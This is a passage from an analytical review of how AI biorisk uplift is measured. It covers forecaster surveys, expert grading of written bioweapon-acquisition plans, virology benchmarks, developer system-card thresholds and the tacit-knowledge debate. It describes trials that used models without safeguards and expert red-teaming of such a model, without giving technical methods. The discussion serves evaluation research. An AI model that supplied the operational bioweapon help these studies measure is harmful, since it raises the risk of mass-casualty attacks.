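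### When forecasters expected too little of AI

In an earlier survey by the same institute, experts and superforecasters erred in the opposite direction. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked them when AI would reach various capabilities relevant to biological risk. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most respondents thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

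Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research, and another 17% in wet-lab research alone, so most had laboratory knowledge. The superforecasters' predicted dates were also too late, so their advantage in the Active Site survey does not extend to every question about AI and biology.

The forecasters may have given late dates partly because they overestimated virologists. The question compared AI with people, and a forecaster who expects the people to score very well will expect AI to take longer to catch up. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that individual virologists were worse than the test's makers had expected at finding the answer that their colleagues agreed on, and that an AI model released in February 2024 had already beaten the median expert. If the forecasters did overestimate virologists, then experts in both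 surveys overestimated how well people would do. The evidence for this is thin, because the forecasters could equally have underestimated the speed of progress in AI.

o3's test results were public by the time of the Active Site survey. Forecasters who had seen AI outscore virologists on tests may have concluded that it would greatly help novices in the lab. METR says the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test results alone.

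Experts in the earlier survey seemed to treat the written test as a close stand-in for practical ability. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. In the trial, novices could use the model that had matched the top team on the test, and about one in twenty completed the core tasks, which were simpler than making influenza virus.

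How much AI helps depends heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biological tasks done on a computer. The Active Site forecasts implied a ratio of 2.25, which would have been too low for those tasks and was probably too high for the laboratory.

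The 15 forecasters who most accurately predicted novices' performance in the survey by Parry and colleagues estimated a similar level of danger to the whole sample. Before they knew the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. The middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. When Parry and colleagues asked people to assume that 50% of novices succeeded at the core tasks instead of 5%, the median rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. A tenfold increase in novices' success thus raised the estimated risk about fourfold, far less than the variation among forecasters.

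## Expert grading of written plans and test answers

In most studies of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology, participants write a plan or answer questions instead of doing laboratory work, and experts score their responses. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, and even Active Site's harmless tasks took eight weeks. A volunteer can write a plan in a day or two, and the plan can cover stages that no trial could allow, such as obtaining or releasing an agent.

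An expert who scores a plan's feasibility is predicting what would happen if someone followed it. She can make the same mistakes as the virologists who forecast the trial, but hers are harder to detect because nobody carries out the plan.

### Where graders judge difficulty

Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns. Experts leave out many steps when they describe a procedure from memory, so a rubric written that way may give no points for a step where beginners get stuck. Rubrics can also miss how steps fit together, so a plan that contains every step but has two in the wrong order might still get full marks. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an automated grader on AI-written instructions for common laboratory procedures.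 They name the sequence of steps and the clarity of the instructions as problems for rubric design.

Graders also decide which errors are fatal, and that should depend on whether a novice would find the error in time. A novice whose plan relies on a product the supplier no longer sells will find out when she tries to order it, but one who chooses the wrong material may lose weeks if the problem doesn't show until the final test. An expert reading the plan sees both mistakes immediately and may mark them equally harshly.

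A pass mark can hide a gain or exaggerate one. Suppose plans need 8 points out of 10 to pass. If AI raises every plan from 5 points to 7, the pass rate stays at zero. If AI raises every plan from 7.5 to 8, the pass rate goes from zero to 100%, although the plans improved by only a quarter as much.

A biologist grading a plan or test answer may read "keep the cells in suitable conditions" and not notice that the writer never stated the conditions, because the biologist already knows them. A beginner would learn almost nothing from the same instruction.

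### What a missing step does to a plan's chances

Suppose a plan for a 20-step task leaves out three essential steps, and a novice who follows it has a 50% chance of working out each one. If she does everything else correctly, her chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. An expert who mentally fills in the three steps without noticing will think the plan is complete.

Now suppose that novices with AI write plans that leave out only one essential step. Their chance of success is one in two, so AI has quadrupled it. Different ways of grading the same plans give very different results:

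| | Three steps missing | One step missing | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fills the gaps | Pass | Pass | None |
| Grader fails any plan with a gap | Fail | Fail | None |
| Rubric counts the steps present | 85% | 95% | 1.1 times |
| Novice's chance of success | 12.5% | 50% | 4 times |

Both graders conclude that AI makes no difference, although the lenient one overestimates novices and the strict one underestimates them. Rubric scores show an improvement, but they are a poor measure of how much the novice's chances of success have changed.

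The strict grader would be further off if beginners could easily repair the plans. If each of 100 plans has one flaw that a beginner has a 90% chance of noticing and fixing, about 90 of the plans would work, but the grader would fail all 100. To grade such plans well, she needs to know how often beginners recover from each mistake, and experts tend to lack this kind of knowledge about novices.

The right grade also depends on who will carry out the plan. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on two trials of novices with AI, notes that researchers have barely studied what happens when a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or automated equipment perform it. Trained staff might supply the missing steps, in which case a grader who fills the gaps is predicting correctly, but automated equipment would follow the plan as written.

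### Written-plan trials in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10 on measures including accuracy and completeness.

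GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". The experts may have gained more because they knew better what to ask or which answers to trust, but with 25 people in each arm, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

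In the same month, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which teams of three wrote whole plans for an attack in a fictional scenario. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. Experts rated the plans' viability on a nine-point scale and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without the model. Because each plan came from a team, there were few plans to compare, and the study could have missed a moderate effect.

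Both results concern models that are long out of date, but they are still useful as examples of method. OpenAI soon changed its method. For GPT-4o, released later in 2024, it wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous agents for national security purposes. It randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse risky questions. OpenAI reported pass rates, so the results depended on where the graders set the pass mark as well as on the quality of the answers.

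Anthropic's 2025 trials returned to grading whole plans. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's public account of the model's tests and safety, describes giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps. The average scores were 63% with AI and 25% without it, a ratio just under the company's threshold.

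The ratio of 2.5 between the scores compares the quality of the plans, and the ratio of people who would succeed could be quite different. Suppose a project has three essential stages, the scores of 0.25 without AI and 0.63 with it are the chances of getting each stage right, and success at one stage doesn't affect the others. Then 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the people without AI would have a fully correct plan, compared with 0.63³, or 25%, of those with it, which is a ratio of 16. If instead every plan contained the same fatal mistake, everyone would fail with or without AI. Threat modelling can help a company choose between such possibilities, but it relies on experts' views about which stages stop novices.

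### Graders and novices in the latest system cards

In 2026, developers' main question about biology shifted from novices to experts. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns models that help people with basic technical backgrounds. Its CB-2 threshold concerns models that could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

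When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" threshold as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for "High" and for the next level, "Critical". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold, even though results on the tests for that level had fallen slightly.

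Once a company treats a model as able to help novices, it has less reason to measure how much the model helps them. Expert graders still have a large role, but they increasingly score the work of other experts.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. Their system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes an exercise in which people used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders gave the highest overall rating to a team of phage experts, but no report from tests of this model or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

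The graders also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants, 13 of 16 in the phage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the teams used all 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast.

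Graders making this kind of estimate may repeat the error that Hinds found when experts predicted how long novices would take. If they underestimate how long the work would take without AI, they will also underestimate how much time AI saves. The estimate also depends on whom they picture doing the work, since a phage specialist and a science graduate would need very different amounts of time. A team can also quickly produce a plan that would fail, as the low feasibility scores show.

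The card describes the model's mistakes as subtle. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and exaggerated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A specialist can spot such faults in a report and mark it down. A novice using the same model probably could not, so the grade is a better guide to the plan's quality than to whether a beginner could repair it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed that decision.

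OpenAI's latest test of ideas for threats used experts in place of novices. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw sensitive information out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate how an adversary without specialised knowledge would begin. They concluded that the model was weak at producing creative or novel scenarios.

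An expert who leaves technical terms out of her prompts still recognises which answers are worth pursuing, which could make the model seem more useful to a novice than it is. Minimal prompts could also make it seem less useful, because a real beginner might keep asking for weeks. The experts' verdict also concerns novelty, which matters for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold but much less to a beginner who wants help with a known threat.

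Turner describes another test in the same card, in which the research group Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra design and run several weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The test involved no novices, and OpenAI states that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift.

Outsiders find it hard to check the judgments behind these results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards with the STREAM reporting standard and found that developers generally reported example test material and detailed testing conditions less well than other items. Without an example question or a rubric, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 60% came from a hard test or an easy one.

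### Tests that experts write

Some assessments use questions with fixed answers instead of graded plans. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. They built its 322 questions from contributions by dozens of virologists with doctorates. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, and some include images. The team wanted questions that were relevant to real work and hard to answer by searching, and other experts checked them.

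A fixed answer key removes the grader's discretion over each reply, but experts still decide what to ask. If they favour questions that are hard to look up, that choice will make people with only the internet do badly. AI will then seem to help more than it would on the mix of easy and hard questions in a real project. Experts are also likely to suggest problems they remember struggling with. A beginner may never reach those problems, or may get stuck on something no expert thought to ask about.

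OpenAI tested its model o1 on similar material, using 50 open-ended questions drawn from troubleshooting that virologists and molecular biologists had done in their careers. On a separate multiple-choice test, the median expert scored 57%, and what the company calls the consensus expert baseline was 80%. Every model beat the median expert but not the consensus baseline, so whether AI had reached "expert level" depended on the baseline used.

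Virologists with internet access averaged only about 22% on Virology Capabilities Test questions that the test's makers had matched to their specialties. Each question has several statements, and test takers earn credit only by picking every true one and no false ones, so an expert can judge most of the statements correctly and still get no credit for the question.

Suppose each question has five statements, all equally hard, and that getting one right does not affect the others. A person who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right. The same calculation gives a rough idea of what lies behind other scores on the test, including those of novices from a 2026 trial:

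| | Questions fully correct | Implied accuracy on each statement |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with internet only | 5% | 55% |
| Experts with internet only | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with internet and AI | 28% | 77% |

Novices with AI did more than five times as well as novices without it when scored on whole questions, and about 1.4 times as well when scored on single statements. Scoring whole questions is right if a single wrong judgment would ruin an experiment, while scoring single statements is better if a person can correct mistakes along the way. Choosing a score therefore means assuming how well beginners can recover from mistakes, as a grader also does when deciding whether an error is fatal.

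Expert scores are also no longer a useful upper limit for judging models. GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests in April 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a similar result for a model that followed in June. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

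### Novices with AI against experts

The novice scores in the table come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). This trial is also the source of the figure of 4.16 in the review that compared computer and laboratory work. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, each assigned to just one condition. The AI users could choose among several leading models from mid-2025.

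AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an overall figure with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It seems to be an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high.

Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three.

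| Average score | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas novices had up to an hour and a half in these three tests, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time. The scores of novices without AI barely changed as they worked, but an expert who knows where to look might have used the extra time better. Only two novices attempted each question, which also weakens the comparison. The results are good evidence that AI greatly improved novices' answers, but weaker evidence that it made them better than virologists.

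Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. So when a model outperforms virologists, experts can't assume that a novice using it will too.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology design task, which the researchers graded with a rubric. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the task. They suspect that novices could therefore read the paper instead of searching for information, which would mean that the paper made up for not having AI.

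The researchers accidentally left one required item out of that task's instructions for human participants. The item accounted for 3 of the 10 grading criteria in the last part. They scored people on the other seven criteria and AI models on all ten, so an answer that met only those seven would get 100% for that part if a person wrote it and 70% if a model did. The published scores for people and models on this task are therefore not strictly comparable.

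The trial offers some evidence that novices overlook their own mistakes. When participants said they were 100% confident, their answers scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without it. Someone certain that her plan is complete has little reason to look for a missing step. This is a reason to doubt that novices will repair their plans, although they would learn more from a failed experiment than they did from a written test.

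### What would validate a grade

Agreement between graders is the easiest thing to check, but raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of plans and agree on 80% of them. Even if they passed plans at random, they would agree on 68%, because both would pass 64% and both would fail 4%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

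(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these graders agree much less than the 80% suggests.

Disagreement between graders also limits how small an effect a study can detect. OpenAI's 2024 trial had 25 experts in each arm. If one grader had scored each answer, and graders' scores typically strayed two points from a fair mark, the averages of two such arms would differ by about 0.6 points from grading error alone. The observed gain was 0.88 points. Having several graders score each answer would reduce this error if they worked separately. If graders discuss a plan until they agree, only their scores from before the discussion show how reliable the grading is.

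Graders also should not know who used AI, and hiding the names may not be enough to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues found that AI users' written responses were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. A grader might recognise the style and score the plan according to her opinion of AI, or mistake length and numbered steps for completeness.

Graders who agree can still all be wrong, especially if they trained in similar laboratories and fill in the same gaps in a plan. Validating their grades requires checking whether plans with higher grades succeed more often when novices follow them. The OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic trials could not check this because nobody carried out the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe how their results would translate to a laboratory as an urgent open question, and Persaud and colleagues say that their automated grader needs a more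 rigorous test of its accuracy.

The Active Site trial provides a partial check, because every AI user who succeeded at the DNA task had a workable plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues classified those plans after the trial ended, which is easier than grading a plan before anyone has tried it.

A proper test of expert grading could use a harmless task. Novices would write plans, and experts would score each plan and estimate its writer's chance of succeeding with it. The novices would then carry out all their plans, including those the experts had failed, to show how many flaws beginners can fix. Experienced technicians would follow copies of the same plans exactly as written. If a plan failed for both the novice and the technicians, the plan was probably at fault. If it worked only for the technicians, the grader may have judged the plan correctly but misjudged the novice's ability to carry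 it out.

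## Arguments from bench experience and historical cases

Scholars of biological weapons programmes were debating what untrained people could do long before anyone surveyed virologists or ran a trial. Many conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop almost any novice, while some laboratory biologists reply that beginners can learn the ordinary skills in weeks. Both sides are estimating how hard the work is for novices, but they seldom give a number. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calls a lone terrorist making a biological weapon in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy", which implies a success rate near zero. His comment appears in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of a book on weapons programmes. Jia and colleagues write that basic laboratory competence is "within reach of a broad, non-expert audience", which could mean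 20% of people or 80%.

Both claims could be true, because Hymans is writing about building a finished weapon of mass destruction, and Jia and colleagues about learning laboratory skills. If half of all novices could learn the laboratory work, and one in a hundred of those could manage everything else, one in 200 would succeed. They still disagree about how much a person would have to manage beyond the laboratory work to cause serious harm.

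### Evidence from weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the fullest case for a high barrier. Her 2014 book, the subject of the roundtable, compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The American and Soviet programmes produced weapons, but these disappointed their armed forces. The other three never had a working weapon by her definition.

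*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives her most telling example, from the Soviet programme. An institute in Russia designed two weapons and sent samples and extensive instructions to plants elsewhere. The plants' staff could not make either weapon until the designers came to work beside them. One plant took five years, including three after the visit, while staff adapted the procedure to their own equipment and conditions.

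This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the same plant failed before the visit and made progress after it. But the staff were trained and were attempting factory production, which differs from a beginner's laboratory work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also relies partly on interviews with former weapons scientists, and people who travelled to help a struggling plant may overrate their contribution.

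In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that small programmes face the same constraints as large ones, and that secrecy worsens those constraints by restricting how knowledge spreads. Applying the argument to AI in her 2026 article, she argues that a chatbot's instructions are one more written document, and that most assessments cover only the first stage of a long process whose later stages each need different skills.

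Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, studied the people who assess such threats. According to Patel's write-up of a talk she gave in 2013, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge a weapon requires. Her cases include the mobile weapons laboratories that US intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had, according to Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger*, an announcement for a talk on her book. If Vogel is right, official estimates of what people can do with documents and equipment are too high, as the virologists' forecasts were. She is more cautious in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, where she writes that the ways weapons skills spread from former Soviet scientists "remain poorly understood".

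In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) agree that debates about weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but add that information technology has partly eroded it. In their view, estimates drawn from old programmes will go out of date. All five programmes in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book ended before online video was common, and both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

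### What five programmes can show

Five programmes are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if half of all covert programmes succeeded, three in a row would fail one time in eight. Only one of the five, Aum Shinrikyo's, was not run by a state.

The programmes also failed for several reasons at once. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes their results to eight factors, three inside a programme (such as management style) and five outside it (such as foreign help). With eight factors and only five programmes, nobody can work out how much each factor mattered. In the roundtable, Alexander Montgomery wanted a table comparing all five programmes on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in complex ways that a table might oversimplify.

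Hymans suggested instead that the Soviet programme achieved more than the Iraqi one because its size and fragmentation let scientists escape political control, which Iraqi scientists could not do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from free, and that South Africa's programme did have freedom, which its director used for personal gain. She attributed Iraq's failure to violent political interference, inexpert staff, interruptions, secrecy and poor organisation. Only one of these causes is a lack of expertise, and we cannot tell from the Iraqi case whether expert staff would have succeeded under the same rulers.

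Whether a programme failed also depends on what counts as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only weapons that could cause mass casualties. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme did what its leaders mainly wanted, which was to supply weapons for assassinations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition also excludes a 1984 attack by a religious group in Oregon, which she regards as crude and local, but a reader who commented on Second Thoughts' essay cites it as relatively successful.

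Aum Shinrikyo is the case people cite most often when discussing terrorists. It had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but its biological attack harmed nobody. In the Second Thoughts essay, Abi Olvera concludes that even specialists fail if they lack experience with the particular steps. The commenter, who has worked with DNA, instead blames freakish incompetence that another group might not repeat, and this single case fits either explanation.

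A lone novice would face different obstacles from any of these programmes. They would not have to deal with rivalry between ministries or long distances between facilities, but they would still need secrecy, and would have less money and no colleagues to learn from.

Estimates of difficulty can also influence the people they describe. In the roundtable, Philip Egert relays a statement by al-Qaeda's then deputy leader, reported in the book, that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants officials to talk about the difficulties. Montgomery wonders whether it might be better to let such groups waste their efforts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that biological weapons are difficult but feasible, and that a goal out of reach in one setting may be within reach in another. If she is right, experts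 who publicly overestimate novices may do some harm by encouraging them.

### The self-taught attacker

Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on their report, says they devote a chapter to his notes, which describe him choosing between alternatives and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. They judge that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory work scientists do with animal viruses. If so, a similarly determined person could presumably learn the biology too.

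The case shows that someone can learn demanding technical work alone, but not how many people can. One success in ten serious attempts would be a rate of 10%, and one in a thousand would be 0.1%. The number of attempts is hard to know because people who give up seldom leave notes. The attacker also wrote his account partly as a manual for followers, so he had a motive to make the work look achievable.

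Complexity is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a beginner. A long procedure can be easier to learn than a short one if its mistakes show immediately and the short one's stay hidden for days. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses in her book that living organisms change and respond to handling, which makes them less predictable than the materials in nuclear weapons. The same problem arises when comparing organisms with chemicals. Brent and McKelvey's ranking is an expert judgment about which of two tasks is harder. The Active Site designers made a similar judgment when they expected DNA assembly to be the easiest of their three core tasks, and they were badly wrong.

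Brent and McKelvey also argue that know-how stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They therefore split a technical project into the elements it needs to succeed and ask whether an AI model can describe each one. They report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that safety assessments should stop presuming that tacit knowledge protects against misuse.

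Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this kind of argument in her 2026 article, though she does not discuss their report by name. She objects that it treats tacit knowledge as tips that someone could write down, which leaves out skills people do not know they have. She adds that accurate instructions do not give anyone the skill to follow them, and that a novice cannot tell when instructions are wrong.

The Active Site trial supports her last point. Its novices had newer models than Brent and McKelvey used, but many evidently failed to notice the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found on the DNA task. The result may differ from Brent and McKelvey's partly because different people asked the questions, and the 2025 models gave poor answers to poorly written ones. This obstacle should shrink as models make fewer mistakes, but novices would still lack manual skill.

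Recent reviews also differ on tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI systems can provide some kinds of it, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts. The latter review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

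### Students, hobbyists and the people who gave up

Jia and colleagues object to treating tacit knowledge as one barrier. They argue that grouping basic techniques with diagnosing unfamiliar failures makes tacit knowledge as a whole look harder to overcome than it is. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the skills people learn fastest.

As evidence that those skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022. They also cite the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems, and amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home, some of them teenagers.

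These examples show that large numbers of people can learn laboratory work without rare talent, but they are much weaker evidence about what people can learn alone. Degree students have teachers, tested procedures and years of practice. iGEM teams usually have academic advisers and a university laboratory, and their members divide the work, so a student may compete successfully while doing mostly computer modelling. Beginners in a community laboratory can ask a more experienced person for help, which participants in the Active Site trial could not do.

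The examples also leave out everyone who tried and gave up. A teenager who grows bacteria successfully at home may write about it online, while one whose cultures die will probably throw them away. If 1,000 people tried and 30 succeeded, a reader might find 30 encouraging accounts and nothing about the other 970. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to register hobbyists before they begin and follow all of them.

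*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* starts from the premise that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Help from experts may also explain why most participants in the Los Alamos pilot succeeded despite this barrier.

### Whose training scientists remember

Laboratory experience cannot settle how large the gap is between having instructions and carrying them out, because biologists cite it in support of opposite conclusions. Olvera reports that biologists with years of laboratory work describe the gap as enormous. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience to argue that it is often small.

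The essay's sixty years of combined experience are also limited evidence of how novices learn. That is between eight and nine years for each of its seven authors, most of it presumably after they had stopped being beginners. The relevant evidence is seven people's early training and whatever they saw of their students.

Even a scientist with a perfect memory would have seen a skewed sample of learners, because slow learners are more likely to leave biology. Suppose that half of all beginners need two weeks to learn a technique and the other half need ten, for an average of six. If 80% of the quick learners stay in biology but only 20% of the slow ones do, the average among those who stay is 3.6 weeks. A biologist who relied on her colleagues' honest reports of how long they took would underestimate the average beginner's learning time by 40%. Like the curse of knowledge, this bias would lead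 experts to underestimate difficulty, but asking them to think harder about their own early days would not remove it.

Biologists who remember their doctoral research may instead overestimate how long a beginner would need for a standard technique with plenty of videos online. Olvera writes that scientists often describe biological work as months of failed attempts. But much of a doctorate is spent on experiments that nobody has done before, some of which could never have worked.

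Biologists may also overestimate how much novices need mentors. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, where people learn by watching someone and then teach the next person. A biologist who has only seen people learn this way may think a mentor is necessary when one is only helpful.

### Comparing the claims with trial results

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested some of these claims directly, because its novices had no teacher. Here are Jia and colleagues' learning times beside the results for the 76 people without AI:

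| Skill | Estimated learning time | Result after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | 78% measured liquids accurately |
| Running a whole procedure | Weeks to months | 55% kept cells alive, 18% assembled DNA, 12% produced a harmless virus |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Not measured separately |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Not measured separately |
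| Diagnosing undocumented failures | Years | Not tested |

Most people learned to measure liquids faster than the estimate of weeks. Half of the group met the standard within about three days, but 17 people never met it. A typical learning time leaves out people who never learn, so it cannot be converted into a success rate. The estimate of "weeks to months" for the longer procedures is also so wide that almost any result would fit it.

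Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can measure liquids properly. The median in the trial's internet group was only eight, but each attempt involved preparing 15 samples, so eight attempts meant at least 120 small measurements. If Olvera is counting single measurements, the trial's novices needed more practice than her students did.

The results for keeping cells alive are the best evidence against a strong version of the high-barrier view. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that people can pass on unconscious personal skills only by working side by side for a long time, yet more than half of the group passed this task without a teacher. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey the skills needed for this task better than text does, which would explain why participants valued videos so highly.

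Novices with AI passed the cell task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The models may have supplied tacit knowledge, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they sometimes can. A simpler explanation is that the models gave participants clear step-by-step instructions, which are explicit knowledge. Hong and colleagues found such instructions in the participants' conversations with the models.

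Success rates were low for the other two core tasks, but they reflect bad plans and the trial's rules as well as manual skill. This makes them weaker evidence for a high barrier than they first appear.

Several of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main claims remain untested. Participants worked separately, so the trial could not test whether novices can build up the knowledge that a team shares. It also did not test whether they could set up a laboratory or link the stages of a project. Because the trial took place in a professional laboratory, it did not test Olvera's warning that a person in a garage might not learn for weeks why their cultures had failed.

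In the Soviet example, most of the delay came from adapting a working procedure to a new site. Researchers could safely test whether novices face the same problem by having them learn a harmless technique in one laboratory and then try to repeat it in another, with different equipment and no one to ask for help. If most succeeded within a few days, the Soviet delay would be weak evidence about small-scale work. If most had to start again almost from the beginning, success rates from a single well-equipped laboratory would overstate what the same people could do elsewhere.

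## Tests of ways to correct expert estimates

Laboratory trials take months, so evaluators will keep asking biologists what novices can do. Psychologists and exam boards have tested several ways to improve estimates of how other people will perform. Warnings, advice to take the other person's view, and pressure to be accurate did little. Judges improved more when they were shown how people had performed, but they also believed false results when shown those. Hardly anyone has tried these methods on biologists estimating novices' success in a wet lab.

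### Warnings, instructions and incentives

Most experiments with warnings concern hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think they or others could have predicted it. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, list earlier experiments in which telling people about the bias or asking them to work hard made no difference. Tullis and Feder cite *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (Pohl and Hell, 1996) as evidence that explicit warnings don't help. But Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, say warnings have had limited success.

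Even a warning that people follow can make some estimates worse, because they don't learn from it which estimates are wrong. If a warning had persuaded Active Site's designers to halve their planned success rates for novices without AI, their estimate for assembling DNA would have fallen from 58.5% to 29%, much closer to the actual 18%. But their estimate for keeping cells alive, which was almost right at 53%, would have fallen to 27%, half the actual rate. They would still have ranked DNA assembly as the easiest of the three core tasks.

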